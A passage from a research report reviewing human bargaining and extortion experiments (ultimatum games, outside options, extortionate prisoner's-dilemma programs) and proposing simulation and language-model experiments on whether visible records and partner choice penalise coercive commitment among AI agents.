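| No computer players | 11% | 10% |

Nearly all the aggressive demands in the top left cell were for exactly 70%. People copied the computer players only when they knew such players existed and their opponent could not leave. Without the computer players, people had no shared idea of what an inflexible opponent would demand, and the outside option did not affect how often they opened aggressively.

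The exit worked as a deterrent because people used it. Most people offered less than a third left. But some also left when accepting would have paid them more, which the researchers attribute to a dislike of unequal deals. In the condition with both computer players and exits, the responder left immediately in 18% of games even when two people were matched. Each departure wasted a third of the sum because each player received only a third. These losses offset the gains from faster agreement, so overall efficiency was no better than without the exit.

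About 10% to 13% of people demanded more than two thirds even when their opponent could leave. They kept doing so in later games, although their opponents routinely turned them down. Players met a random partner in each game, and nobody could see how a partner had behaved before. A person who always made harsh demands therefore lost individual deals but not the chance to bargain with someone new.

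### Resisting an extortioner

An extortion strategy pressures the other player through a pattern of moves, so the victim may not recognise it as a demand. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Two cooperators got 30 cents each, two defectors got 10 cents each, and a lone defector got 50 cents while its partner got nothing.

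Two programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning that they encouraged cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the other player. A person playing against any of the four would earn the most in the long run by cooperating in every round. The table gives average earnings per round in cents. The last two columns are calculated from the programs' rules for a long game in which the person always cooperates.

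| Program | Program earned | Person earned | Program, if the person always cooperated | Person, if always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 | 12.8 | 37.3 | 19.1 |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 25.4 |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with the generous programs in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortionate ones in 34.2%. If people had followed their financial interest, the extortionate programs would have earned more than the generous ones.

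People resisted the extortioners from the start, and their resistance hardly weakened. They cooperated with the extortioners in 30.3% of the first ten rounds and 39.7% of the last ten, an increase that was not statistically significant. Against the generous programs, the rate rose from 53.0% to 76.0%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the extortioners' opponents never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 people in the generous conditions.

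Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that this concern may be an important reason why extortion failed.

A simpler rule, reciprocity, could also account for much of the resistance. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time when the other player had just cooperated and 22.0% of the time when it had not. Someone who always followed these two rates would be expected to cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones, close to what people did. The rates come from the same data, so this isn't an independent test. Still, it shows that people could have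 resisted extortion just by reciprocating, without recognising or resenting it. Learned agents that play something like tit-for-tat also reciprocate.

The result was different in another laboratory experiment, where people played for longer and knew they were facing a program. Once they had learned how it behaved, they cooperated with extortionate and generous programs at similar rates, and the extortionate programs earned more.

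D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other settings, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

Milinski, in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, points out that rejecting an unfair offer in a one-shot ultimatum game cannot teach the proposer anything useful, whereas resistance in a repeated game might discipline an extortioner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people played 49 rounds, and in two conditions some or all of them could earn a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. Partners often defected against extortionate players, but the extortionate players did not become more cooperative. In the condition without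 a bonus, they earned less from the game than generous players did, and their strategy paid only when the researchers added the bonus.

A bargainer who earns outside income from being tough may therefore stay tough even when resistance makes each negotiation less profitable. The same might be true of a trained agent whose designers reward it for beating its counterparts instead of for its own total payoff.

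### When people can choose whom they deal with

The exits in the bargaining experiment gave people a fixed payment, but in a market, what someone gets by leaving depends on who else is available. Debove, André and Baumard (2015), in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, start from a puzzle in earlier experiments on dividing money. People competing to be chosen as partners tend to become either too generous or too selfish to split the money evenly.

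Debove and colleagues argue that the explanation lies in outside options. In their experiment with people, their simulated population of agents and their mathematical model, partner choice led to equal divisions only when the participants had equal outside options. This fits the bargaining models, in which being able to leave protects a player only if it has a good enough alternative.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups. In the main condition, only one randomly chosen member of each group could choose partners, by replacing one of the others after every ten rounds. Of the 29 people in this position, 13 behaved as extortioners.

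These 13 extortioners cooperated in 37.1% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2%. In groups without an extortioner, both sides cooperated in 51.9% of rounds. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, 5 cents more than people in the same position who did not extort. According to *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, their partners averaged 16.1 cents, 6 cents less than partners of non-extortioners.

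Extortion lost money against people who were stuck with the extortioner but made money when the extortioner could replace its victims. The two experiments also differed in whether people or programs played the extortioners. But the 2016 result matches the prediction in Atakan and Ekmekci's bargaining model that being able to leave makes a tough player tougher if the other side has poor alternatives.

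People may also choose a hard bargainer to act for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), subgroups elected representatives for a game in which everyone had to contribute towards a shared target. Voters favoured representatives who put their own subgroup's success first, even at some risk to the whole community. Some of these representatives acted as extortioners, giving the other subgroups an incentive to contribute while their own subgroup contributed less. A reputation for toughness could therefore attract clients to an agent while driving away bargaining partners, and a company choosing among bargaining agents might prefer the toughest one.

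Some evidence suggests that people avoid stingy partners when they have the choice. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. When the partners were equally fair, people usually chose the richer one. When one was rich and stingy and the other was poor and fair, they prioritized fairness, especially if wealth was likely to change. But this was a modified dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide the money and the other cannot refuse. The chosen partner could be ungenerous but could not insist on a demand, so the experiment can measure whether a stingy reputation loses partners but not whether a tough one wins concessions.

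### Records without exits and exits without records

The table compares the designs by what counterparts knew and whether they could leave.

| Work | Knowledge of past toughness | Leaving or choosing | Effect on tough play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Fischbacher | Proposers saw past rejections | No | Thresholds rose from about 3 to more than 4 |
| Embrey and colleagues | Only behaviour in the current match | No | People imitated inflexible players and fought for longer than predicted |
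| *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* | Only behaviour in the current match | Either player could leave for a third | Aggressive opening demands fell from about 45% to 13% |
| Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski | Only moves in the current match | No | Extortion earned less than generosity |
| Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski | Not the subject of the test | One player could replace others | Extortion paid for that player |
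| Debove and colleagues | Not the subject of the test | Yes, with equal or unequal outside options | Even splits only with equal outside options |
| Raihani and Barclay | Choosers knew how fair each partner was | Yes | People chose fair partners over rich ones, but nobody bargained |

A visible record made people tougher when their counterparts could not leave, and the option to leave made people less aggressive when nobody had a record from earlier matches. None of these experiments let people both see a bargainer's record of tough demands and choose someone else, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

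The two results can't simply be added together, because a bargainer's record changes the value of leaving. Someone who has seen that a bargainer never goes below 70% can leave immediately instead of losing 10% of the sum for every round spent finding out, which would make exit a stronger deterrent. But a record can also convince a counterpart with a poor alternative that holding out is hopeless.

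In the experiment with exits, leaving paid a third and giving in to the computer player paid 30%, so leaving was only slightly better. If leaving had paid 25%, a selfish player who was certain of facing an inflexible opponent would have given in, and better information would have led more people to give in. The researchers conjecture that an exit worth less than 30% would probably have had little effect in their game.

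The experiments with records also differ in which side was tough. Fehr and Fischbacher's tough players were responders who rejected low offers to protect themselves. Their thresholds of just over 4 still left the proposer more than half, whereas the computer players in the exit experiment claimed 70%. People might avoid someone who demands 70% but not someone who rejects 30%, even though both are inflexible.

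### What carries over to trained agents

The rise in responders' thresholds from 3 to 4 is the part of Fehr and Fischbacher's result most likely to carry over, because it served the responders' own financial interest. The baseline threshold of 3 is less likely to carry over. In the baseline, proposers met a new responder each round and saw no record of its past behaviour, so a responder gained nothing by refusing. A learner that maximised its payoff would therefore accept any positive offer, as Coletta and colleagues' selfish responder did after training.

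People also reject offers for reasons other than the amount. *Fairness overrides reputation* (2013) describes earlier experiments in which a proposer could offer a split of $8 to $2 or one alternative. Responders rejected the $2 in 44.4% of cases when the proposer could have offered an even split, but in only 8.9% when the alternative was to keep everything. When the proposer had no choice, 18% still rejected it. A payoff-maximising learner would treat all three offers alike, because each is worth $2. If people leave partners because they blame them for their choices, such learners may not leave.

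Reputation also requires that people care how someone treated others. In an experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, a bystander watched one person divide 100 units with another and could pay to reduce the divider's income. Of the bystanders, 55% punished dividers who gave away less than 50, though they gained nothing from it. Learned agents in the simulations of direct punishment never learned to punish defectors when doing so left them with a net loss. A public record of coercion will do less to discourage it among agents that respond to coercion against others only when they benefit.

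People don't consistently discourage coercion either. Fehr and Fischbacher cite ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, in which the Hadza of Tanzania often punished unfair offers and the Machiguenga of Peru showed little concern about fair sharing. Most participants in the other experiments were European students. An agent trained on human text might therefore learn one group's idea of an acceptable demand and not another's.

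Fairness norms can also make results with people look better or worse than results with learners would. People who walked away from acceptable deals made aggressive demands less profitable, so the option to exit might deter payoff-maximising agents less than it deterred people, at least from demands that left their counterparts slightly more than the outside option. On the other hand, 10% to 13% of people kept making aggressive demands despite constant rejection. A reinforcement learner with enough experience would probably drop a demand that kept failing, unless its designers had fixed it in advance.

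Knowing that an opponent is a machine might matter as much as the opponent's lack of human motives. The students who resisted the 2014 extortioners did not know what they were playing against. People who knew they faced a program, and had time to learn its behaviour, became as cooperative with extortioners as with generous players. It makes little sense to resent a fixed rule. Agents that bargain with other software will often know they are facing a program, especially if they can read each other's code. An agent could therefore profit more easily from a known commitment against them than extortioners did in the experiments where people resisted most.

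Language models fall somewhere between people and selfish learners. One of Coletta and colleagues' responders learned to reject low offers by imitating GPT-4, so a model can reproduce a human norm without having human feelings. It may not do so by default, and its behavior may change if its developers train it further on its own payoffs.

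## Experiments that would test whether partner choice penalizes coercive commitment

A direct test would let agents see a hard bargainer's record and choose another partner, then measure the hard bargainer's total earnings. Researchers could build it mostly from parts they have already tried separately.

### The closest existing experiment

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 people who could replace their partners became extortioners. In a version without replacement, 1 of 17 people in the same position did. People in this position earned an average of 24.3 cents per interaction when they could replace their partners and 20.7 cents when they could not. They replaced partners who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer 51.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for more cooperative partners.

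Partner choice made coercion more common in this experiment, but only the stronger player could choose a partner. Everyone also saw every decision in both versions, so it could not isolate the effect of making decisions visible.

The way the researchers identified extortioners is also a problem. They counted players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and still made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. A player with unusually cooperative partners meets the first condition more easily, so some of the extortioners' 5-cent advantage over other players may reflect the partners they happened to get. Assigning commitment at random would avoid this.

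### The base experiment

In the proposed base experiment, 100 agents play the Nash demand game for many rounds, claiming 3, 5 or 7 from a sum of 10. Each round has four steps:

1. Any agent may announce that it will claim 7. Some announcements bind the agent, and others are bluffs.
2. Under partner choice, each agent picks another, which cannot refuse. Under random matching, the computer picks instead. Either way, an agent has about two matches per round, one from its own pick and on average one from someone else's.
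3. Each agent sees whether its partner has made an announcement, and both make their claims at the same time.
4. The computer adds each agent's announcement and claim to its record.

The experiment crosses the two matching rules with two record conditions. When records are visible, agents see everyone's last ten rounds, both when they pick a partner and when they make a claim. When records are hidden, the agents' labels also change every round, as in Erlei and Meub's markets without reputation, so that agents can't build up private records from their own matches.

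Agents see announcements only after the matching step. If agents saw announcements before matching, they could avoid a hard bargainer by comparing current terms, as the responders did in Krakovská and colleagues' model, and the record would not matter.

The matching step comes from *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. The announcement comes from the theoretical model in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, where players declare that they will reject any proposal below a threshold, and the declaration binds them with a set probability. In that model, every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, probably because the others can agree without the committed player. This is impossible when agents bargain in pairs, so the only way around a commitment is to choose a different partner.

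The experiment must include bluffs because a partner who knows that every announcement binds doesn't need the agent's record to believe its announcements. Without bluffs, a visible record could drive partners away but could not make the agent more credible, which would bias the experiment towards finding that reputation restrains coercion.

Suppose an announcer claims 7, as announced, with probability *b* and otherwise claims 5. A partner that gives way gets 3 for certain, while one that claims 5 gets 5(1 − *b*) on average, so giving way is better when *b* is above 0.4. A record of following through matters if it moves the partner's estimate of *b* across 0.4.

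This suggests a simple starting population:

- 5 committed agents, which always announce and always claim 7
- 10 bluffers, which always announce but claim 5
- 5 flexible agents, which never announce and claim 5
- 80 learners, which choose their partners and claims but cannot announce

Without records, only a third of announcers are committed, so a selfish learner does best by claiming 5 against all of them. With records, it can claim 3 against committed agents and 5 against bluffers.

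### The main measure

The measure compares two gaps in total payoff:

**effect of partner choice = (committed − flexible, under partner choice) − (committed − flexible, under random matching)**

This is a difference in differences, which removes any advantage or disadvantage that commitment has regardless of who picks the partners. The table shows what it would look like if learners followed their narrow interest. The payoffs are approximate points per round, calculated as if every match were with a learner. The last column gives the equivalent gap in the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the partner-selection experiment and assuming everyone else cooperates with partners whose records are good or hidden.

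| Record | Matching | Committed agent | Flexible agent | Gap | Gap between a lone defector and a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Random | 0 | 10 | −10 | +2 |
| Hidden | Partner choice | 0 | 10 | −10 | +2 |
| Visible | Random | 14 | 10 | +4 | −4 |
| Visible | Partner choice | 7 | 10 | −3 | −5 |

When records are visible, partner choice has an effect of −7 in the demand game but only −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where retaliation has already put the defector behind.

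Researchers could test whether results from the prisoner's dilemma carry over to the demand game by running the same learners on both. They would first reproduce the cooperation result, then switch to the demand game's payoffs and add the announcement step. If the learners cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but did not avoid committed agents in the demand game, the difference between the games would be the likely cause.

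Showing that partner choice restrains coercion requires both a negative effect and a lower payoff for committed agents than for flexible agents under partner choice. If learners withheld only a third of their usual picks from committed agents, each committed agent would have about 1.67 matches and earn 11.7 points, compared with 10 for a flexible agent. The effect would be 1.7 − 4, or −2.3, even though committed agents would still earn more.

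Total payoff is the product of matches, agreement rate and share, so the logarithm of the ratio between two agents' payoffs splits into three terms, one for each source of the gap. Suppose a committed agent has 1.6 matches per round, reaches a deal in 90% of them and gets 7 points per deal, while a flexible agent has 2 matches per round, always reaches a deal and gets 5. The terms for the committed agent relative to the flexible one are −0.22 for matches, −0.11 for agreement rate and +0.34 for share. They sum to 0.01, so the two agents earn almost the same, 10.08 and 10 points per round.

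The same calculation under random matching would show how much of the loss in agreements would occur without partner choice. If an agent reaches no deals, the logarithm is undefined, and researchers would have to report the three quantities separately.

### Changing the record

The record could list an agent's last offer, the lowest share it has accepted, the commitments it has made and kept, or the threats it has carried out. Each gives counterparts a different reason to react:

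| The record lists | What a counterpart can work out | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Last offer | How the agent treated its last partner | Whether the agent would have settled for less |
| Lowest accepted share | The most that the agent's acceptance threshold can be | Whether the threshold is lower still |
| Commitments made and kept | How often an announcement leads to a claim of 7 | How the agent behaves without an announcement |
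| Threats carried out | Whether threats have been more than bluffs | How many targets gave in |

Showing partners a list of an agent's kept commitments should increase concessions the most, because it bears directly on whether the agent will give way. Showing only its last offer may drive partners away without adding much credibility. Comparing the two would therefore help separate the effect of credibility on concessions from the effect of coercive offers on partner choice. The comparison would be of little use with scripted agents, because a committed script's last claim is as informative as its whole history, but it becomes useful when agents vary their behaviour.

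Real records may also be wrong. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies marketplaces in which the platform sees only noisy and biased complaints. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language models that could gossip about one another shared mostly positive reports, unlike people. One version of the experiment should therefore let counterparts write the record. If they reported on one another as those models did, the record would understate coercion.

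### Changing the alternatives

Researchers could omit the outside option or make it worth 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 points to an agent that leaves its partner. A selfish learner facing a committed agent should take the 3 points when leaving is worth 2.5 and leave when it is worth 3.5, so the committed agents' agreement rate should drop sharply between these values. A gradual decline would suggest that learners had not fully worked out the payoffs, or that language models were refusing for some other reason. Researchers should also try giving the outside option only to the committed agents, since bargaining theory predicts that good alternatives make it safer to insist.

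Testing scarcity requires two sides, such as buyers and sellers, and a limit of one match per agent per round. With 60 buyers and 40 sellers, 20 buyers go unmatched and earn nothing. A buyer should then prefer 3 points from a committed seller to the risk of being left out, so committed sellers would lose almost no matches. With 40 buyers and 60 sellers, buyers can find flexible sellers, and committed sellers would be the first to go unmatched. Atakan and Ekmekci's market model makes a similar prediction about which side benefits from a reputation for toughness.

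The effect of letting agents refuse partners depends on this limit. If an agent can play any number of matches, a selfish learner has no reason to refuse a committed agent, because it would get 0 instead of 3. If it can play only one match, refusing makes sense when it has more than a 60% chance of then finding a partner who will split evenly, because 5 × 0.6 = 3. Researchers should therefore vary refusal and the limit on matches together.

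The experiments would also need to set how heavily to penalize refusals. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* describes previous research showing that partner choice can benefit either cooperators or defectors, depending in part on the penalties for rejected offers and for not playing.

### Adding threats

A threat version of the game would let an agent demand 3 points and, if refused, make the other agent lose 6 points while losing 1 itself. In one condition, it could threaten only its current partners. In another, it could threaten anyone, including agents that had avoided it. Partner choice should reduce the threatener's income much less in the second condition.

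The record would have to cover targets that paid as well as those that refused. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A target that pays loses 3 and may still suffer the harm, which loses it another 6. It therefore does better to pay only if payment makes the harm more than 50 percentage points less likely. If a threatener attacks 90% of the targets that refuse and 50% of those that pay, the difference is only 40 points, so targets should refuse even though the threatener carries out most of its threats.

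If the record listed only attacks on targets that refused, this threatener would look very credible, and targets would pay when they shouldn't.

### Scripted committed agents among learners

The first test uses the starting population of the base experiment to measure whether commitment pays when researchers decide which agents are committed. Hilbe and colleagues used the same approach when they matched people with programs that followed extortionate or generous rules.

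The 80 learners could be copies of the Q-learners in the partner-selection experiment, which chose a random action 5% of the time and a random partner 10% of the time. Because of the random partner choice, a committed agent would still receive about a tenth of the usual number of picks even if every learner had learned to avoid it.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, populations that combined direct punishment with partner selection were initially the least likely to choose just punishers but eventually the most likely. Measuring early could therefore give the wrong answer, so researchers should measure payoffs after partner choices have settled. They should also report payoffs during training, since an agent that profits from coercion for most of training has already done harm.

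The experiments should vary the number of committed agents from 5 to perhaps 40. Learners who can see records can easily avoid a few committed agents, but they have fewer good alternatives as committed agents become more common.

This test could show that commitment lowers an agent's payoff without showing that agents would learn to give it up. In De Jong and colleagues' work, agents that nobody would play with never got the experience they needed to learn to change.

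### Learners that can choose to commit

In the second test, all 100 agents learn whether to announce and what to claim when their announcement does not bind. The main outcome is how often they commit by the end of training.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) offers a template for this experiment. At each step, its agents decide what to propose, whether to commit to the joint plan, and how to act if there is no joint commitment. The environment enforces the plan only if every agent has committed to it. This rules out coercion because any agent can veto a commitment. To test coercive commitment, the environment would need to enforce one agent's commitment without the others' consent.

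If every announcement binds and matching is random, the population should balance at 40% committed agents, as in the earlier calculation for agents that always demand 7. If committing lowers an agent's score by *c* points per match, this benchmark falls to (2 − *c*)/5, which is 30% when *c* is 0.5.

If agents can see potential partners' records and choose whom to bargain with, and learners avoid committed agents well enough, commitment should disappear. A fall in commitment from about 40% to almost none would be strong evidence that partner choice restrains coercive commitment.

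Learners might not reach these benchmarks. Ellingsen and Miettinen (*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, 2008) analysed a model in which two negotiators can bind themselves at a small cost. If attempts to commit never fail, only three outcomes remain once players rule out strategies that are always worse than another. In two of them, one player gets everything, and in the third, conflict is very likely. If learners reached the two one-sided outcomes equally often, the average would look like an even split, even though no run ended in one. Researchers should therefore report how each run ended as well as the average.

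Researchers would have to start the learners in this test with different habits. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner selection promotes cooperation under two well-known selection rules, but finds that cooperation can emerge from a non-cooperative start only if the agents differ from one another. A demand game probably has the same requirement, because learners that all make the same claims have no reason to prefer one partner over another. In the first test, the scripted agents provide this variety.

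A later version could let agents judge one another instead of reading a fixed record. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents meet in random pairs, start with a reputation of 0 and pass their assessments to neighbours on a social network. The study covers social dilemmas without partner choice. In a demand game, the same method would show whether learners come to treat a claim of 7 as bad conduct, a sign of strength or neither.

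### Language models with and without instructions

The third test replaces the learners with language models. Sarker and colleagues found that accurate trust scores had little effect without instructions on how to use them, so the models should play with no record, with a record alone, and with a record and instructions.

The wording of the instructions could decide the result. Telling models to avoid hard bargainers would build in partner loss, and telling them to take credible demands at face value would build in the concession gain. One version of the instructions should therefore be neutral and only explain what the record measures. Comparing it with a version that recommends avoidance and one that recommends giving way would show how far the wording can move the outcome in each direction.

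The models' objective also needs to be chosen carefully. In Erlei and Meub's markets, total income over 16 rounds was between 150 and 320 when sellers were self-interested or had no stated objective, and 405 when their prompt told them to care about total income. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* notes that a language model responds to its prompt and doesn't necessarily play its best reply, so a penalty that would deter a rational seller may not affect it.

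Researchers could start with a small test of single choices. *SODE* (2026) asked language models for one decision in a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The models saw either nothing about the stranger or a list of recent actions with a score from −5 to +5. A bargaining version would show a model the records of two counterparts and ask it to pick one.

The experiment could give the harsh counterpart more to divide, following Raihani and Barclay, who made people choose between wealth and fairness in a partner. If the harsh counterpart keeps 70%, a selfish model should prefer an even split of 10 until the harsh counterpart's sum exceeds about 16.7, where the remaining 30% is worth 5. If a model still avoided the harsh counterpart at 20, it would lose a point per deal, so its choice would not depend only on its own payoff. Picking the harsh counterpart at 15 would mean the model had failed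 to compare the deals or to use the record.

The full test would need a market. Researchers could add commitments and visible records to *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment in which language-model agents search for one another, negotiate and complete transactions.

The experiments should log which counterparts and records each model examines. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that frontier models focus on the bids they already have instead of investigating other candidates, and trains an agent to overcome this. A model with that habit may stay with a coercive partner because it never looked for another, regardless of how it would have judged the coercive partner's record.

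Experiments with multi-round negotiations also need to measure delay. Liang and Xu calculated how much of the available value their agents obtained before and after subtracting losses from delay. A committed agent's share should be calculated after these losses, since a firm demand may succeed only after several rounds.

The threat version should start with a measurement of how often each model gives in. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* includes scenarios without threats, which could be used to check that the models react to the threat itself.

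Tewolde and colleagues paired every model with every other and calculated how the mix would change if models with higher payoffs became more common. This selection raised cooperation under the mechanisms they tested. The same calculation for committed and flexible agents would show whether commitment spreads when companies and users adopt the agents with the highest payoffs.

### Controls

Sarker and colleagues' controls with fixed and random scores can be used here directly. If committed agents lose as many matches with fixed scores as with real records, the record did not cause the loss. Random scores test whether models react to the mere presence of scores.

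A third control could swap the records of committed and flexible agents. If counterparts avoid flexible agents that carry committed agents' records, the record itself causes the avoidance. The swap also gives an estimate of the concession gain, because a committed agent with a flexible agent's record makes its demand without a history of commitment to support it.

Being recorded may change behaviour even if nobody reads the record. *SODE* includes a condition in which the model is told its choice will update a public score visible to future opponents. In the second and third tests, some agents should get this message while their records stay hidden. Among these agents, a drop in commitments would come from expecting an audience.

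The experiment also needs a partner that learners should easily avoid, such as one that claims the entire sum and leaves others with 0. If learners keep picking it, they have not learned to choose partners, and their failure to avoid committed agents would be little evidence that partner choice doesn't penalize coercive commitment.

### How many runs the tests need

Suppose each learner chooses between a committed and a flexible agent, and a good design should detect a fall in the committed agent's selection rate from 50% to 40%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of choices needed in each arm is:

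**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384**

A slightly more cautious formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. This assumes that the choices are independent.

Choices within one training run are not independent, because the learners adapt to one another. A population that settles on avoiding committed agents can produce thousands of choices that all reflect a single outcome. In Zhao and colleagues' grid model, runs with identical settings could end very differently.

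Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the proportion of the variation that lies between runs. With *m* choices per run, the required number of choices rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table converts this into runs per arm:

| ρ | 100 choices per run | 1,000 choices per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 82 | 79 |

Recording ten times as many choices in each run hardly helps unless ρ is very small. The smallest figures are too low, because the formula works poorly with so few runs. A pilot would have to estimate ρ first.

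The partner-selection experiment had 14 runs. If ρ were 0.05, 14 runs per arm could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 percentage points or more, however many choices each run produced. Fourteen runs were enough to tell widespread cooperation from universal defection, but they might miss a moderate penalty for coercion.

The payoff analysis also has to treat each run as one observation. Researchers would calculate the payoff gap between committed and flexible agents once per run, then compare runs with partner choice to runs with random matching. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* similarly treated each group as one observation.

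If the gap typically varied by 3 points from run to run, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 36 runs in each arm. Sarker and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by giving every condition the same scenarios and proposer orders, then comparing matched sequences. With a correlation of 0.5 between matched runs, 18 pairs would be enough. Testing whether visible records change the effect of partner choice would take four sets of about 71 runs each without matching.

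Testing every combination would take 25,920 runs, because five versions of the record (including none), two matching rules, four outside options, three balances between the two sides, two refusal rules and three threat conditions make 720 combinations, each needing 36 runs. That might be feasible with small Q-learners, but not with language models. A more practical plan is to run the base experiment first, then change one feature at a time and test only the most informative combinations, such as refusal with a limit on matches.

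### Reading the possible results

Researchers should decide before running the experiments which results would count for or against the claim that reputation restrains coercive agents. Entries in the table apply to visible records unless otherwise noted.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Committed agents earn less than flexible ones under partner choice, mainly because they get fewer matches | Supports the claim |
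| Learners that can commit do so much less under partner choice than under random matching | Supports the claim, and shows that learners discover the penalty |
| Committed agents do worse under partner choice than under random matching but still earn more than flexible ones | Partner choice weakens the incentive without removing it, so the claim fails in that market |
| Partner choice leaves the committed agents' advantage unchanged or increases it | Refutes the claim in that market |
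| Committed agents fall behind only when counterparts have good outside options or are on the scarce side | Confines the claim to markets that favour the counterpart |
| Threateners fall behind only when they cannot harm agents that avoid them | Confines the claim to voluntary exchange |
| Committed agents lose as many matches with fixed or random records as with real ones | The loss does not come from reputation |
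| Committed agents fall behind because of a low agreement rate, under both matching rules | Refusals restrain them, and partner choice adds little |

The three tests could also give conflicting results. If scripted commitment lowered payoffs but learners still committed, the likely explanation would be slow learning. Researchers could check by training for longer or by starting the learners with no commitments and seeing whether any appeared. If scripted commitment raised payoffs but learners rarely committed, they may not have discovered that a reputation that lowers payoffs at first can bring better terms later. More capable agents might discover it, so the low rate of commitment would be poor evidence of restraint.

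Language models might avoid committed agents only when their instructions recommend it. Reputation would then restrain coercion only where companies deploying the agents included such instructions. A company would have a reason to include them if avoidance raised its own agent's payoff. But if its agent earned more by accepting 3 than by searching for a better partner, the company would have to give up income to discourage an aggressor that mostly harms others.
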